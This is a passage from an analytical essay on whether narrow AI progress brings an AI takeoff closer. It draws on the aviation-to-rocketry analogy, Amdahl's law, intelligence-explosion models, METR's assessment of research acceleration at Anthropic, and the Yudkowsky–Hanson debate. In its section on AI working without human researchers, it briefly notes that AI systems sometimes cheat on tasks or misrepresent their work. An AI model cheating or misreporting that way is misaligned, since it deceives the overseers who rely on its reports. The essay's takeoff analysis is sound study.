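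But much of American rocketry developed within aviation. Engineering and Science's *Research and Development at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, GALCIT* (1946) traces that laboratory to a small 1936 rocket project at the California Institute of Technology. GALCIT was the institute's aeronautical laboratory, and its director, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, encouraged the project. At first, a gift from one of the group's members funded the work. In 1938 the head of the Army Air Corps asked scientists to work on several problems, including rockets to help aeroplanes take off, and by 1940 the Air Corps was sponsoring the project.

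The group had to make a rocket that pushed steadily for ten to thirty seconds, when little was known about rockets that burned for more than about one second. Other investigators had tried firing a series of short charges, but the thrust came in jerks that strained both pilot and plane. The Air Corps funded the work to get better aeroplanes, and the work also produced better rockets. Caltech dates the name "Jet Propulsion Laboratory" to 1943, and by 1946 the laboratory had more than 385 staff.

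The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's civilian aviation research agency, had been less interested. In 1940 Jerome Hunsaker, a member of its main committee, compared its work on de-icing windshields with Caltech's rocket contract and told von Kármán, "You can have the Buck Rogers job." Expertise in aeroplanes did not make people see that rockets were important. The large rockets came mostly from military missile programmes, and an Army rocket launched the first American satellite in January 1958, before NASA existed.

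NACA, the US aviation research agency, became NASA on 1 October 1958. According to NASA's history of its origins, the new agency started with five NACA sites and 8,240 staff, 8,000 of whom came from NACA. Its budget was about $340 million, more than three times NACA's budget of about $100 million a year, according to another NASA account.

Earlier that year S. Paul Johnston, who sat on a presidential advisory panel, had compared four options for who should run the space programme. He thought a new agency would take too long to set up, the Atomic Energy Commission had no experience in space, and military interests might dominate a Defense Department agency. He wrote that space would be "a logical evolutionary step" for NACA. An organisation built for aeroplanes thus came to lead civilian spaceflight, partly because it already existed.

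NACA's wind tunnels were useful too, though their users had to unlearn some habits. *Applied Research*, part of NASA's history of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people into space, describes tunnel scientists who had spent their careers on aeroplanes and were committed to "streamlined" thinking. A capsule returning from orbit at about five miles a second needs a blunt shape instead. H. Julian Allen of NACA had worked out that such a shape pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it, so most of the heat goes into the air rather than the vehicle. The engineers tested the new shapes in tunnels built for aircraft. According to Defense Media Network's *NACA*, NACA's research also led to blunt nose cones for the Thor, Jupiter and Atlas missiles.

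People and companies also moved from aeroplanes to rockets. Chris Kraft fixed problems with a Navy jet fighter before becoming NASA's first flight director. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance system had earlier developed navigation instruments for aircraft. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one of the three stages of the Saturn V Moon rocket, and all three were aircraft manufacturers experienced in building light, strong structures. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet satellite launches, had trained as an aircraft designer.

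Some of the evidence for continuity comes from organisations with a reason to stress it. NASA (2023) credits federal investment in NACA and NASA with the core technologies for flight "in air and space". According to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, from the same history of Project Mercury, a NACA committee chairman estimated by early 1958 that about 55 per cent of the agency's activity already applied to space flight. But NACA's engineers were by then increasing such work because they expected to get the space programme, so the figure is better evidence of how quickly an aviation agency could change direction than of how much ordinary aeroplane research helped rockets.

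We also can't know from the history what would have happened without aeroplanes. Artillery might have supplied some of the same knowledge. Ernst Mach photographed the shock waves around bullets in the 1880s, before anyone had flown an aeroplane. Perhaps without aviation, people would have reached the Moon ten years later, or fifty. Still, rocket builders used a great deal that aviation had produced, even though rockets work on different principles from aeroplanes. A difference in principles therefore doesn't show that earlier progress contributes nothing.

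### Counterparts in AI

Several of aviation's contributions have plausible counterparts in AI.

| What aviation supplied | How rocket builders used it | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnels | To test capsules and nose cones | Computer chips and software for running experiments |
| Trained engineers | To staff NASA and its contractors | Researchers who learned their trade on narrow systems |
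| A paying customer | To fund rockets for aircraft take-off | Businesses that would buy an early version of a new kind of AI |
| An existing organisation | To run the civilian space programme | Laboratories that build today's models |

Chips may carry over to a new kind of AI better than wind tunnels did to rockets, because the same chips can run many kinds of algorithm. A paying customer is less certain. If Byrnes is right that his new kind of AI will be too cheap to need early sales, it will have no equivalent of the Air Corps, which paid for the work of Caltech's rocket group.

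Rocket builders could reuse work on aeroplanes because both craft have to be light and to pass through the same air. A new kind of AI might share fewer problems with today's models than rockets share with aeroplanes, in which case its builders would find less to reuse.

However, a model that writes software can do some of the work of building an AI that operates on entirely different principles. This direct contribution is *a* in the growth model. Aeroplanes made no such contribution to the design of rockets, so the comparison could lead us to set *a* too low, even if Brooks is right that AGI needs a new invention.

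### Three rival analogies

The story of the Wright brothers appeals to people who expect a small team to build the first AGI. In December 1903 the brothers, who made bicycles, flew an aeroplane nine days after Samuel Langley's machine, built with War Department money, crashed into the Potomac River. Anyone who applies their example to AI assumes that insight matters more than resources and that being first brings a large advantage.

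The Wrights' story fits the first assumption better than the second. Their first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 37 metres. Armies found little use for aeroplanes for years. By 1909, Louis Blériot had crossed the English Channel in a French aeroplane. The Wrights' flight also built on earlier work. The brothers had studied Otto Lilienthal's gliding experiments and tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and they used a petrol engine, a technology the motor industry was already improving.

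How surprising the Wright brothers' success looks depends on how broadly we define their field. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if we count balloons and airships. Someone who thinks that crowded fields progress smoothly can therefore count the Wrights as an exception if the field is flight, but not if it is powered aeroplanes. The same ambiguity would arise if a small group built AGI by an unusual method.

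Yudkowsky assumes that self-improvement has a sharp threshold when he compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers to build the first reactor. Each layer brought the pile closer to the point where a reaction would sustain itself, and the fifty-seventh was enough to take it past that point.

The nuclear pile illustrates a sudden takeoff much better than the Moon rocket does, but it gives less support to the idea that earlier progress is irrelevant. The last layer would have done nothing without the layers beneath it. If narrow AI contributes to takeoff in the same way, it brings the threshold closer even while nothing dramatic happens. The physicists counted neutrons as the pile grew and predicted roughly which layer would be enough. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how close AI research is to sustaining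 itself.

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) uses rockets to make a different point, in a fictional dialogue where people are building ever more powerful spaceplanes but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws of motion. A researcher named Beth worries that nobody knows how to aim a craft so that it reaches the Moon. She wants to begin with a simpler problem, such as how fast a cannonball must go to circle the Earth for ever. Her critics think she should work on real vehicles.

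The dialogue concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It illustrates the view that the necessary theory is missing, but gives no evidence for it. One could reply that engineers with spaceplanes could improve their aim by fitting a rough curve to their failed attempts. Yudkowsky's supporters doubt that basic science can catch up so quickly when somebody needs it.

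Even if Yudkowsky is right about the missing theory, progress on the spaceplanes still matters. Better engines do little to help Beth learn how to aim, but they shorten the time she has before someone launches. Similarly, narrow AI progress could bring takeoff forward, leaving less time for safety research.

### What lies between the air and the Moon

The first reader to comment on Brooks's essay objected that the space between the air and the Moon is mostly empty, whereas the commenter expected many partial systems between today's AI and human-level AI. These systems would be useful in themselves and would teach us about the mind. The commenter suggested organic chemistry as a better comparison. People once thought that the molecules of living things required a special vital force, and chemists then learned to make more and more complicated ones.

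An AI that can do half of a researcher's work is valuable, whereas a vehicle that gets only halfway to the Moon is not much use for landing there. This supports Christiano's view that developers will build the intermediate systems. But a system can be useful without leading to AGI, just as an aeroplane is useful without leading to the Moon. The commenter accepts this, noting that useful intermediate systems might encourage people to keep building longer ladders as well as parts of the eventual rocket.

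Rockets, too, were useful long before they carried anyone to the Moon. They lifted weapons and scientific instruments, and in 1958, eleven years before the first landing, detectors on the first American satellites found belts of radiation around the Earth. These uses show that a technology based on new principles can have a long and useful middle period of its own, although they don't show that aeroplanes lead to the Moon, because they came from rocketry and not aviation. Byrnes therefore has to explain why his new kind of AI would not have such a period.

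### What an analogy can settle

People who talk about AI sometimes assume that any movement towards a goal brings us closer to achieving it, or that work on one technology contributes nothing to another that operates on different principles. Neither assumption is reliable as a general rule. Dreyfus's tree is a counterexample to the first, and Caltech's rocket project is a counterexample to the second.

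We can't learn which of these cases AI resembles by collecting more of them. The Moon rocket suggests that narrow progress reaches a dead end, while the chain reaction suggests that it builds up to an explosion. Someone who already believes either can choose the analogy that fits, as Brooks says he did. An analogy that works for one question may also fail for another. Flight has evolved several times without making any animal dominant, whereas the one species that does science took over the planet. So even if flying machines are a fair guide to how technologies borrow from each other, they could be a poor guide to how much power AGI would give its owner.

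The comparison can at least suggest what to measure. Aviation helped rocketry through test equipment, trained people, money and organisations, and we can look for each of these in AI. We can also measure the direct contribution that aviation lacked, by checking how much faster researchers build new AI systems with a coding model.

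## Whether narrow progress brings takeoff closer

Better narrow AI can bring takeoff closer by speeding up AI research or by earning money. It speeds up research by taking over parts of an AI researcher's job, such as writing code, so each new system takes less time to build. When customers pay for useful AI, its makers spend the money on chips and researchers. A coding model can help in both ways, while a protein predictor helps mainly by earning money.

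### Coding, mathematics and chip design

A team improves a language model in cycles. Researchers think of a change to the way the model learns and write code to test it on a small model. The experiment then runs on chips, which may take days. The team works out what the results mean and builds the best changes into its next large model. With an AI that codes well, the team spends less time writing code, and if the AI can also find faults, the team spends less time finding out what went wrong. The next model arrives sooner, and if it codes even better, the following cycle is shorter still.

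AI companies have already handed much of this work to AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Both figures come from Anthropic.

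Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output need not have grown as much, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

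Skill at mathematics helps researchers find more efficient algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, discovered improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 such savings in a row. Still, AlphaEvolve was itself built on language models, so AI was speeding up the training of its own successors.

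A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, but Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. AI that designs better chips could therefore bring forward a takeoff that is still several years away, but it would have little time to contribute during a takeoff that lasts weeks.

Even if today's methods won't lead to AGI, as Byrnes believes of language models, a coding model can help people build a different kind of AI. Faster coding helps a lot if reaching AGI takes thousands of trials, but very little if it takes one deep idea. In that case, narrow progress could even delay takeoff by drawing talented people into improving language models when they might otherwise have looked for the idea.

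### Why the slowest tasks dominate

Suppose AI does a share f of research work s times faster than people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The denominator is the time a project now takes, as a share of the time it used to take. The part AI hasn't changed still takes 1 − f, and the rest shrinks from f to f/s. This formula is Amdahl's law, which originally described how much faster a program runs on many processors.

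Take a project that used to need 100 days of work, and let AI do its share 20 times faster:

| Share automated | Days of AI work | Days of human work | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 50 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 99% | 5 | 1 | 17 | 100 |

If AI does 80 per cent of a 100-day job 20 times as fast as people would, the job takes 24 days, and people's work takes up 20 of them. Making the AI twice as fast would save only two more days, while automating half of what people still do would save nine and a half. At 99 per cent automation, the AI's work takes most of the time, so its speed matters again.

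The value of a narrow skill therefore depends on what AI can already do. When people wrote all the code, a better coding model sped up one of the largest parts of the job. Once AI writes code far faster than people can, further gains in coding speed save hardly any time. The most important skills are then those people still have to supply, such as choosing which experiment to run, noticing that a result is too good to be true, or keeping a project on course for a month. Progress in a skill the job doesn't require, such as playing Go, doesn't change f.

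Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs rather than on human work. A large run can take three months or more, and a cleverer researcher has to wait just as long. This waiting time counts towards 1 − f until someone finds a way to train models faster or to do without the run.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the same reasoning to human judgement. Where an AI can't infer what people want, somebody has to tell it and check the result. In Liang's model, better AI reduces this effort per task but never removes it, and a task twice as large still needs twice as much human attention. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from assuming that a fixed share of decisions needs a person, and names AI that learns on the job as the most likely way for that assumption to fail.

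The formula also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed. This can make it too pessimistic, because a team that can produce code with almost no effort can save some of the time people used to spend on judgement by testing 50 ideas instead of deciding which five to test. It can also make the formula too optimistic, because AI can add work for people, who may have to read what it wrote.

### From products to chips

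The revenue route doesn't require the AI itself to contribute to research. A company sells a product, investors lend or invest more because of the sales, and the company buys chips and hires researchers. With more chips it can train larger models and run more experiments. Computer games helped neural networks in a similar way. Gamers paid for the development of graphics chips, and in 2012 researchers used two of those chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning.

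Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total. Chan and colleagues say AI companies are spending a larger fraction of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did together.

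When chip factories are running at full capacity, a company that earns more can outbid its rivals for chips, but the total supply stays the same. Revenue then affects which company leads more than it affects when takeoff begins. Over several years, high prices pay for new factories and power stations, so revenue can also change when takeoff begins. A company that sells a popular model also needs chips to run it for millions of people, which leaves fewer for its researchers' experiments.

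If takeoff lasts weeks, nobody will have time to build a chip factory. The leading project will have to use existing chips, and earlier sales of narrow AI will have paid for many of them.

Disappointing products can delay takeoff. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by following hand-written rules. When these proved expensive to maintain and prone to mistakes on unusual inputs, funding fell for AI research in general, including for approaches unrelated to expert systems.

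### When software progress can feed itself

Both routes could bring AGI forward by years without making the progress after it sudden. Whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does the research is a separate question. Most of the formal work on it concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives accelerating progress while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Economists measure the balance between these effects by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research done so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added research capacity outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows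 down if r is below 1. In the growth model of takeoff, an r above 1 corresponds to a positive e.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of the total takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
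| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

An r of 1.2 meets the condition for an explosion, but by the fourth doubling the interval has shortened only from 12 months to about 8. A takeoff that lasts months therefore needs either a much higher r or a very fast start. A fast start is plausible because a company that automates its research could run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

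Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r by comparing how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen with how quickly the number of researchers has grown. Image-recognition programs took about 15 months to become twice as efficient to run. For language models, the computing power needed for training halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months. Some of the fall in running costs came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so the authors estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months. That is probably faster than research effort has grown, and their range for r is roughly 1 to 4. They think an explosion is plausible and could produce dramatically better AI within months.

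Their figures come mostly from methods that have done well. They also looked at algorithms across computer science and found that, for large problems, close to half of the families had barely improved in decades. If AGI requires an entirely new kind of software, we can't assume that software will improve as quickly as language models have.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a single r treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do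 limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of automated labour doesn't grow.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, defined by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Based on the spread of lengths across METR's 96 tasks, each doubling would automate about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributed just under half of the trend to better software and calculated capability returns of 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

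Returns to research on AI efficiency are much closer to the threshold of 1. AI has become twice as efficient roughly every 9 months, while the research workforce has doubled about every 10, which gives returns of 1.07. If efficiency doubles every 6 months, as Forethought estimates, returns would be about 1.6. The two estimates differ largely because nobody outside the AI companies has good data on how quickly efficiency doubles.

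Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a plausible range, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen.

These results suggest that a narrow AI that is good at making other software run with less computing power could matter, because it would raise efficiency, which was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations.

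### Whether scarce chips would stop it

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of them may spend their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu asked how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can get around the shortage, for example by designing smaller and cleverer experiments, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits useful research effort.

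When the elasticity is below 1, an explosion is possible only if software improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, so whether an explosion is possible depends largely on the elasticity.

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured how far the companies shifted from people to chips as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the basic model the elasticity was 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. Another version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those experiments have become more expensive relative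 to wages because the models have grown so quickly. The elasticity in this version was about zero, which would rule out an explosion under any normal assumption about how hard new ideas are to find.

The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The underlying disagreement is over whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. Sometimes they do, and automated researchers might get better at using them this way, but some improvements may appear only at full scale.

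Tadepalli's model covers the chips that run automated researchers but leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training runs, so scarce chips could prevent an explosion even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

Each round of self-improvement might also pass on less than it gained. Critics who call the process "lossy" expect this because researchers duplicate one another's work, wait for slow training runs and fix what the last change broke. In their survey of self-improving AI, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. If it learns from unreliable feedback, errors can build up from one round to the next.

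How much friction matters depends on how far r is above 1. Suppose friction removes a tenth of each gain. An r of 1.07 would fall to 0.96 and the explosion would die out, while an r of 1.6 would fall to 1.44 and the explosion would only slow somewhat. Estimates based on human laboratories' past progress already include their friction, so only the additional friction of automated research should count. Even a loop that dies out leaves better AI behind, which may still bring AGI sooner.

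### Evidence from inside the companies

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, reviewed employee survey results, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

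The doubling is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

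Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press quote METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change.

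The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, which could be the effect of the same change a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

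METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so the dispute is over what kept progress fast during 2026. There is little public evidence on that. AI probably contributed something, given how much of the work it now does. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if AI contributed most of the doubling, it must have sped up the research work itself by well over a factor of two, because progress also depends on chips and data. By Amdahl's formula, if research work that AI can speed up takes 60 per cent of the time needed for progress, AI must make that work six times faster to double the overall pace.

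Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling driven by extra automated labour would refute the strictest claims that scarce chips limit progress, which imply that such labour should hardly have helped, but chips could still become the limit later.

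OpenAI's figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onward. OpenAI had tested how well each model predicted a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, around seven times as fast.

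An online commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI may have caught up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, by solving the problem and then applying two years of ordinary human research at once. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because OpenAI was making most of its progress in later stages of training. The sevenfold figure thus compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

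Pretraining scores also miss a good deal of the difference in capability between models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's data show that pretraining has sped up, but provide little evidence about whether AI was the cause.

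AI systems have a mixed record when they work without human researchers. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and that in some situations predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. An automated pipeline also came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

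These weaknesses are compatible with METR's doubling. AI can be unreliable on its own and still greatly speed up a team that catches its mistakes. Under Amdahl's formula, the work that people must still do limits how much faster the team can go. That limit rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining work, and Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over much more of it within a few years.

### What forecasters made of it

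Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's doubling and its 80 per cent figure to conclude that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

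The doubts about METR's figures also apply to the forecast. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, most of the 1.7x speed-up disappears. The forecast also depends on the acceleration continuing to increase. If AGI was four years away at the old pace, a constant 1.7x speed-up would cut that to about 28 months. For AGI to arrive much sooner, AI has to keep taking over the tasks that now hold researchers back. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

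### Fields where AI can't practise

AI that transforms AI research may not become good at everything else. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Critics describe a "Goodhart singularity" in which automated researchers push test scores up ever faster while skills that are hard to test lag behind. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and the team acknowledged that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

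Chan and colleagues explain why the gap could be large. Models recently improved at coding and mathematics by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeeded, which works because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can change a training method and see whether the resulting model improves. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes months and gives an unclear result.

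This objection works better against sudden superintelligence than against the research route. Automated researchers could still help AI surpass people at AI research sooner. They might also find ways for AI to learn from much less data. We know this is possible because a surgeon becomes competent after hundreds of operations rather than millions. But nobody knows how long it would take to find such a method. Until then, AI could be far ahead of people in software while its progress in medicine or politics is held up by a lack of evidence.

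Takeoff would then be uneven, with weeks of rapid progress in some fields and years of slower progress in others. In the slower fields, earlier narrow AI could matter more than it does for AI research. A program that reliably predicts protein structures can spare scientists months of laboratory work. Its predictions would still be useful to a much more capable AI that was short of biological data.

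## What narrow progress tells forecasters about takeoff

Narrow progress could be evidence about takeoff even if it did nothing to cause it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. But an event helps us choose between two views only if it is more likely on one than on the other. Suppose an event had a 60 per cent chance on one view and a 20 per cent chance on the other. If it happened, the odds in favour of the first view would triple. If it had a 60 per cent chance on both views, the odds would stay the same, however impressive the event was.

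Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. People easily get it wrong after the event, when they reconstruct what a view must have implied. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger suggest asking a theory's supporters for their predictions before declaring that the theory has failed. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research group, and felt that critics had often skipped this step.

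### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won all five formal games of Go against Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It was superhuman after three days, and became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

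In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a better player by discarding all of it. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead with a simple design, without buying parts from a wider market of AI companies. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any recursive self-improvement.

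Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. AlphaGo's success could still support his argument. If it had a 10 per cent chance on his view and a 5 per cent chance on Hanson's, it would favour his by two to one. He thought something like this was true, writing that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

Hanson disagreed about the 5 per cent. Replying to an earlier post by Yudkowsky about Go, he granted in *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but he thought this was rare. He later added that computer scientists had long had simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He doubted that a few such tools could ever do the work of a whole economy, and a Go program doesn't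 test that.

Others questioned whether the advance was sudden. Brundage (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than its best rival. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.) DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would surpass people in four years. He was off by only about a year.

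Before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage wrote that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive. AlphaGo Zero did that on four of Google's specialised chips, so his explanation fits this result less well. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky reviewed the record in 2021, Christiano thought the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was close to the trend, but AlphaGo Zero was not. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo Zero some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. Part of the gain came from extra hardware, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate large gaps. Even so, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaGo Zero had arrived about ten years early.

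That is a large jump by Grace's measure, which counts years of progress at the past rate. Christiano attributes it to how few people had been trying to build better Go programs. He thinks such jumps are common in neglected fields and rare in big industries, where many people are looking for the next improvement. Yudkowsky expects AGI to be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, an invention that matters before any industry forms around it. AlphaGo Zero shows that one laboratory can leap years ahead in a neglected field. To apply this example to takeoff, we would need to know whether the decisive step in AI research will be neglected too.

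The lack of self-improvement can also be evidence for a more gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky later said that if AI can become very capable just by growing larger, it might spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any intelligence explosion began. Narrow AI would then have more time to affect the world.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

A single event is easy to over-read, so it helps to look at a whole set of predictions. About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions in the published collection of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts and talks. Its author kept to questions on which strong evidence had since come in, and asked whose followers the events would have surprised more. Five of the calls seemed fairly clear:

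| Question | Who did better | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, with its hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Leading systems make no use of it |
| Would AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Emulations look as distant as in 2008 |
| Could AI systems easily pass on what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers adapt trained networks to new tasks |
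| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Most systems now share one basic design |
| Did algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Progress needed vastly larger training runs |

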